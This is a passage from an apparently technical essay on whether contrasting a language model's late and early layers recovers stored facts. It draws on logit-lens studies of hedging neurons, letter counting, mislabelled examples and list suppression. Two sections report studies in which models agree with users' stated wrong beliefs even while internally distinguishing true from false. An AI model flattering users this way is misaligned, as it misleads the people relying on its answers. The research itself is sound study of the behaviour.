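| a | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The same model, with the same stored fact, gives opposite results depending on which earlier layer is contrasted with the last. Using the layer before recall favours "Paris", because the token's late drop is small compared with its earlier rise, but using the second-to-last layer penalises "Paris" and selects "a".

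The average-token effect mostly shifts probability from capitals to common words, rather than from right capitals to wrong ones. Lv and colleagues fitted one constant part to all 225 prompts, so that part cannot depend on which country the prompt names. It should lower "Lyon" about as much as "Paris". A contrast that spans only this change would disrupt the sentence more often than it would swap one city for another.

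Late layers can also hedge by shrinking all the differences between logits together, which lowers the model's confidence but barely changes the ranking. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" that do this in the last feed-forward blocks of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 7B and other models. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely change any logit directly. But they make the running state longer, so the final rescaling step shrinks the rest of it, and the differences between logits shrink too. One such neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raised the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident errors.

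Layer contrast turns this harmless change into a reversal. If the last layer only shrinks the logits by a factor c, the gap between the right and wrong answers goes from g_M to

g_N = c × g_M, with c between 0 and 1

and the difference between their contrast scores is

g_N − g_M = (c − 1) × g_M

This has the opposite sign to g_M, so contrast puts whichever answer was behind in front. With c = 0.8, a right answer that led by 2 ends up 0.4 behind. A wrong answer that led by 2 also ends up behind, which corrects the error. In both cases contrast reverses the ranking without recovering a stored fact, so it can raise the score only on a test where the leading answer is usually wrong.

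TruthfulQA is such a test for LLaMA-7B, which ranked the true answer first on only about a quarter of the questions in the single-answer version. Hedging may therefore help explain why contrast with layer 30, two layers from the end, gave this model unusually high multiple-choice scores. If so, the true answers need not have gained any factual support in the last two layers. This is only a conjecture, because those layers do more than shrink logits. Researchers could test it by dividing the final prediction by a sharpened copy of itself, instead of by an earlier layer's prediction, and checking whether the scores rise by as much.

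### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They looked for these mainly in Pythia 410M because its public training text let them count how often each token occurs. When this model was less certain, its prediction tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies, and these neurons help control how close it is.

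If such a neuron adds α log p(x) to the logit of each token x, where p(x) is the token's frequency, it changes the gap between answers A and B by

α × [log p(A) − log p(B)]

A contrast that spans the last layer includes this amount in full. It favours common words if α is positive and rare words if α is negative. With α = −0.2, an answer gains about 0.92 on a competitor that is a hundred times as common, whether or not the answer is true.

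One neuron in Pythia 410M has this kind of negative effect. When active, it makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, which brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

The frequency explanation therefore does not depend only on early layers predicting common words. A last layer can itself favour rare words, and contrast would boost the ones it raises. The last-layer heads that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 instead favour common words such as "the" and "and", so the direction of the bias, which is unrelated to which answer is true, probably varies with the model and the prompt.

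### Wrong letter counts in newer models

Late suppression also occurs in more recent models, though the clearest evidence comes from a task other than recall. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models how often a letter appears in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most of the models did about as well as guessing. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the word identified the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model answered wrongly.

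Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to track how far the model's chosen answer was ahead of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always answers 1, the second-to-last feed-forward block widened this lead by about 4 percentage points. The last layer's attention added 9 points and its feed-forward block added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late change, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block. Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

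Here the wrong answer gains on the right one, rather than both losing to common words. Contrasting with a layer just before these changes would probably strengthen the error. But the averages cover only cases the model got wrong, where the wrong answer always finishes ahead, so they do not show how often late layers do harm. A lead in probability can also grow just because the whole prediction becomes sharper. The classifier worked less well at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information may never have reached that position.

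### Prompts with wrongly labelled examples

The clearest reversals occur when the prompt is misleading. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models labelled examples and then a new item to classify. The labels were all correct in one version of the prompt and consistently wrong in another, with every positive review labelled "negative", for example.

The experiments covered 11 models, including GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama-2-7B and four sizes of Pythia, on 14 text-classification datasets for tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. Most prompts had up to 40 examples, and each combination of model and dataset had 1,000 prompts. The accuracy figures correct for a model's general preference for some labels over others.

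At early layers, accuracy under the logit lens was similar with right and wrong examples. It diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers, which were nearly the same across datasets for a given model. These fell between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. After these layers, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. With wrong examples, stopping Llama-2-7B after layer 19 of 32 gave better results than the full model on all 14 datasets.

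The researchers also switched off either the late attention heads or the late feed-forward blocks to see which caused the fall. The table gives the average accuracy with wrong examples, in percent.

| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

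Removing GPT-J's late layers entirely gained ten points. Removing just the late attention heads gained nearly as much, while removing the feed-forward blocks had almost no effect. With correct examples, GPT-J lost only 1.5 points without its late layers. The results for the other two models are much less clear, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the cause to a few attention heads. They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, which would let them copy the wrong label. Using only a toy task with labels such as "sport" and "animal", they picked the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. Removing these five closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correctly and wrongly labelled examples across the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correctly labelled examples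 fell by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. On the toy task, the chosen heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, while random heads showed almost no difference.

The early layers were evidently using the labels' ordinary meanings. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a set of film reviews, stopping early no longer gave results better than chance, whereas it did with the original words. This is evidence against the possibility that the models had simply learned a new meaning for each label, in which case the early layers would not have held right answers that were later lost.

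This is close to the worst case for layer contrast. Stopping early replaces the final prediction with the early one, whereas contrast subtracts the early prediction from the final one. If layer 16 favours the right label and the final layer favours the wrong one, contrast increases the wrong label's lead. Contrast could correct the error only if the early layer favoured the wrong label more strongly than the final layer did, and Halawi and colleagues found the opposite on average.

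The result is strong evidence that late layers can move a model away from the right answer, but it applies only indirectly to factual questions. Classifying a review depends more on understanding language than on recalling a stored fact, and the wrong answers here came from the prompt. Someone who gives a model 40 consistently mislabelled examples may even want the 41st to follow the pattern. Errors copied from supplied examples also resemble the errors about supplied documents that Chuang set aside.

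### Wrong opinions from the user

Two later studies test knowledge more directly. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and added a sentence in which the user states a belief in a wrong answer. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed no strong preference between the right answer and the user's in the first ten layers. Over roughly layers 16 to 19, the model came to favour the right answer when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but shifted towards the wrong one when the prompt included it.

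In this case a wrong answer rises late on knowledge questions, but unlike in GPT-J, the model never strongly favoured the right answer first, so the late layers did not overturn an answer that had already formed. Contrasting with one of the first ten layers would mostly keep the final ranking of answers, and so keep the error. If the contrast used a layer partway through the shift, it would increase the score of the user's answer because that answer is still rising.

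Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined the same behaviour with trivia questions. Silencing a few attention heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging whether statements were true barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model could still tell true from false when it agreed with the user. However, a logit-lens measurement on three models suggests that late reversals weaken as models get larger. In Gemma-2-2B the signal peaked in the middle layers at 127% above its final level, while in Llama-3.1-70B it never exceeded its final level. The reversals in small models may therefore be a poor guide to where larger ones go wrong.

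### Answers that rise and then fall for good reason

A right answer can also lose probability in the late layers without the model making an error. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Such questions have many right answers, but the model must not give the same one twice.

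Yan and Jia decoded what each attention and feed-forward block added to the state just before each answer. In the middle layers, attention brought in the name of the country, artist or actor. Feed-forward blocks from the middle layers onwards then raised all three answers, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the answers already on the list, and the feed-forward blocks lowered them further. After "Beijing", for example, the model would raise both "Beijing" and "Shanghai" as Chinese cities and then lower "Beijing".

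Contrast with a layer just before this suppression would rightly favour "Shanghai", but it would do so because "Beijing" had already appeared, since both are Chinese cities. This may be one reason contrasting layers made GPT-2 Medium's text so much less repetitive. It also means that a token's rise or fall in late layers is not a reliable sign of whether it is true.

### Recall and amplification

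Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot easily tell where a model recalls a fact from its parameters and where it only amplifies one it recalled earlier. A model may store the same fact in several places, so both processes can happen in the same layers. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the feed-forward block in layer 10 does most of the recall, but Lv and colleagues describe the important attention head in that layer as amplifying whichever answer the model is confident about.

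Extending the earlier formula for the gap between the right and wrong answers shows why this matters:

g_N = c × g_M + r

Here r is the support for the right answer that later layers newly retrieve, and c is the factor by which they multiply the existing gap. Values of c above 1 mean amplification, and values below 1 mean hedging. The difference between the contrast scores is then

g_N − g_M = (c − 1) × g_M + r

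Layer contrast uses only this total. In the invented example below, later layers either retrieve new support (r = 2, c = 1) or only amplify (r = 0, c = 3).

| Early gap | Final gap with retrieval | Final gap with amplification | Contrast difference with retrieval | Contrast difference with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

Retrieval and amplification look identical when the early layer already favours the right answer. They differ when it favours the wrong one, because retrieval corrects the error while amplification makes it worse.

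A late rise in right answers therefore gives the stored-fact explanation only weak evidence that late layers add knowledge. Those layers may be amplifying whichever answer was already ahead, in which case they would amplify a mistaken early guess just as readily. But for the late-shift explanation, finding the right answer in earlier layers is not enough to show that the late rise is just amplification, since later layers may have retrieved the fact again from another place.

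Separating retrieval from amplification requires questions on which the early layer favours a wrong answer but the model has stored the right one. Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct, which left about 70% of the countries but only 10 to 15% of the artists and actors. This selection excluded the errors on which the two would have given different results.
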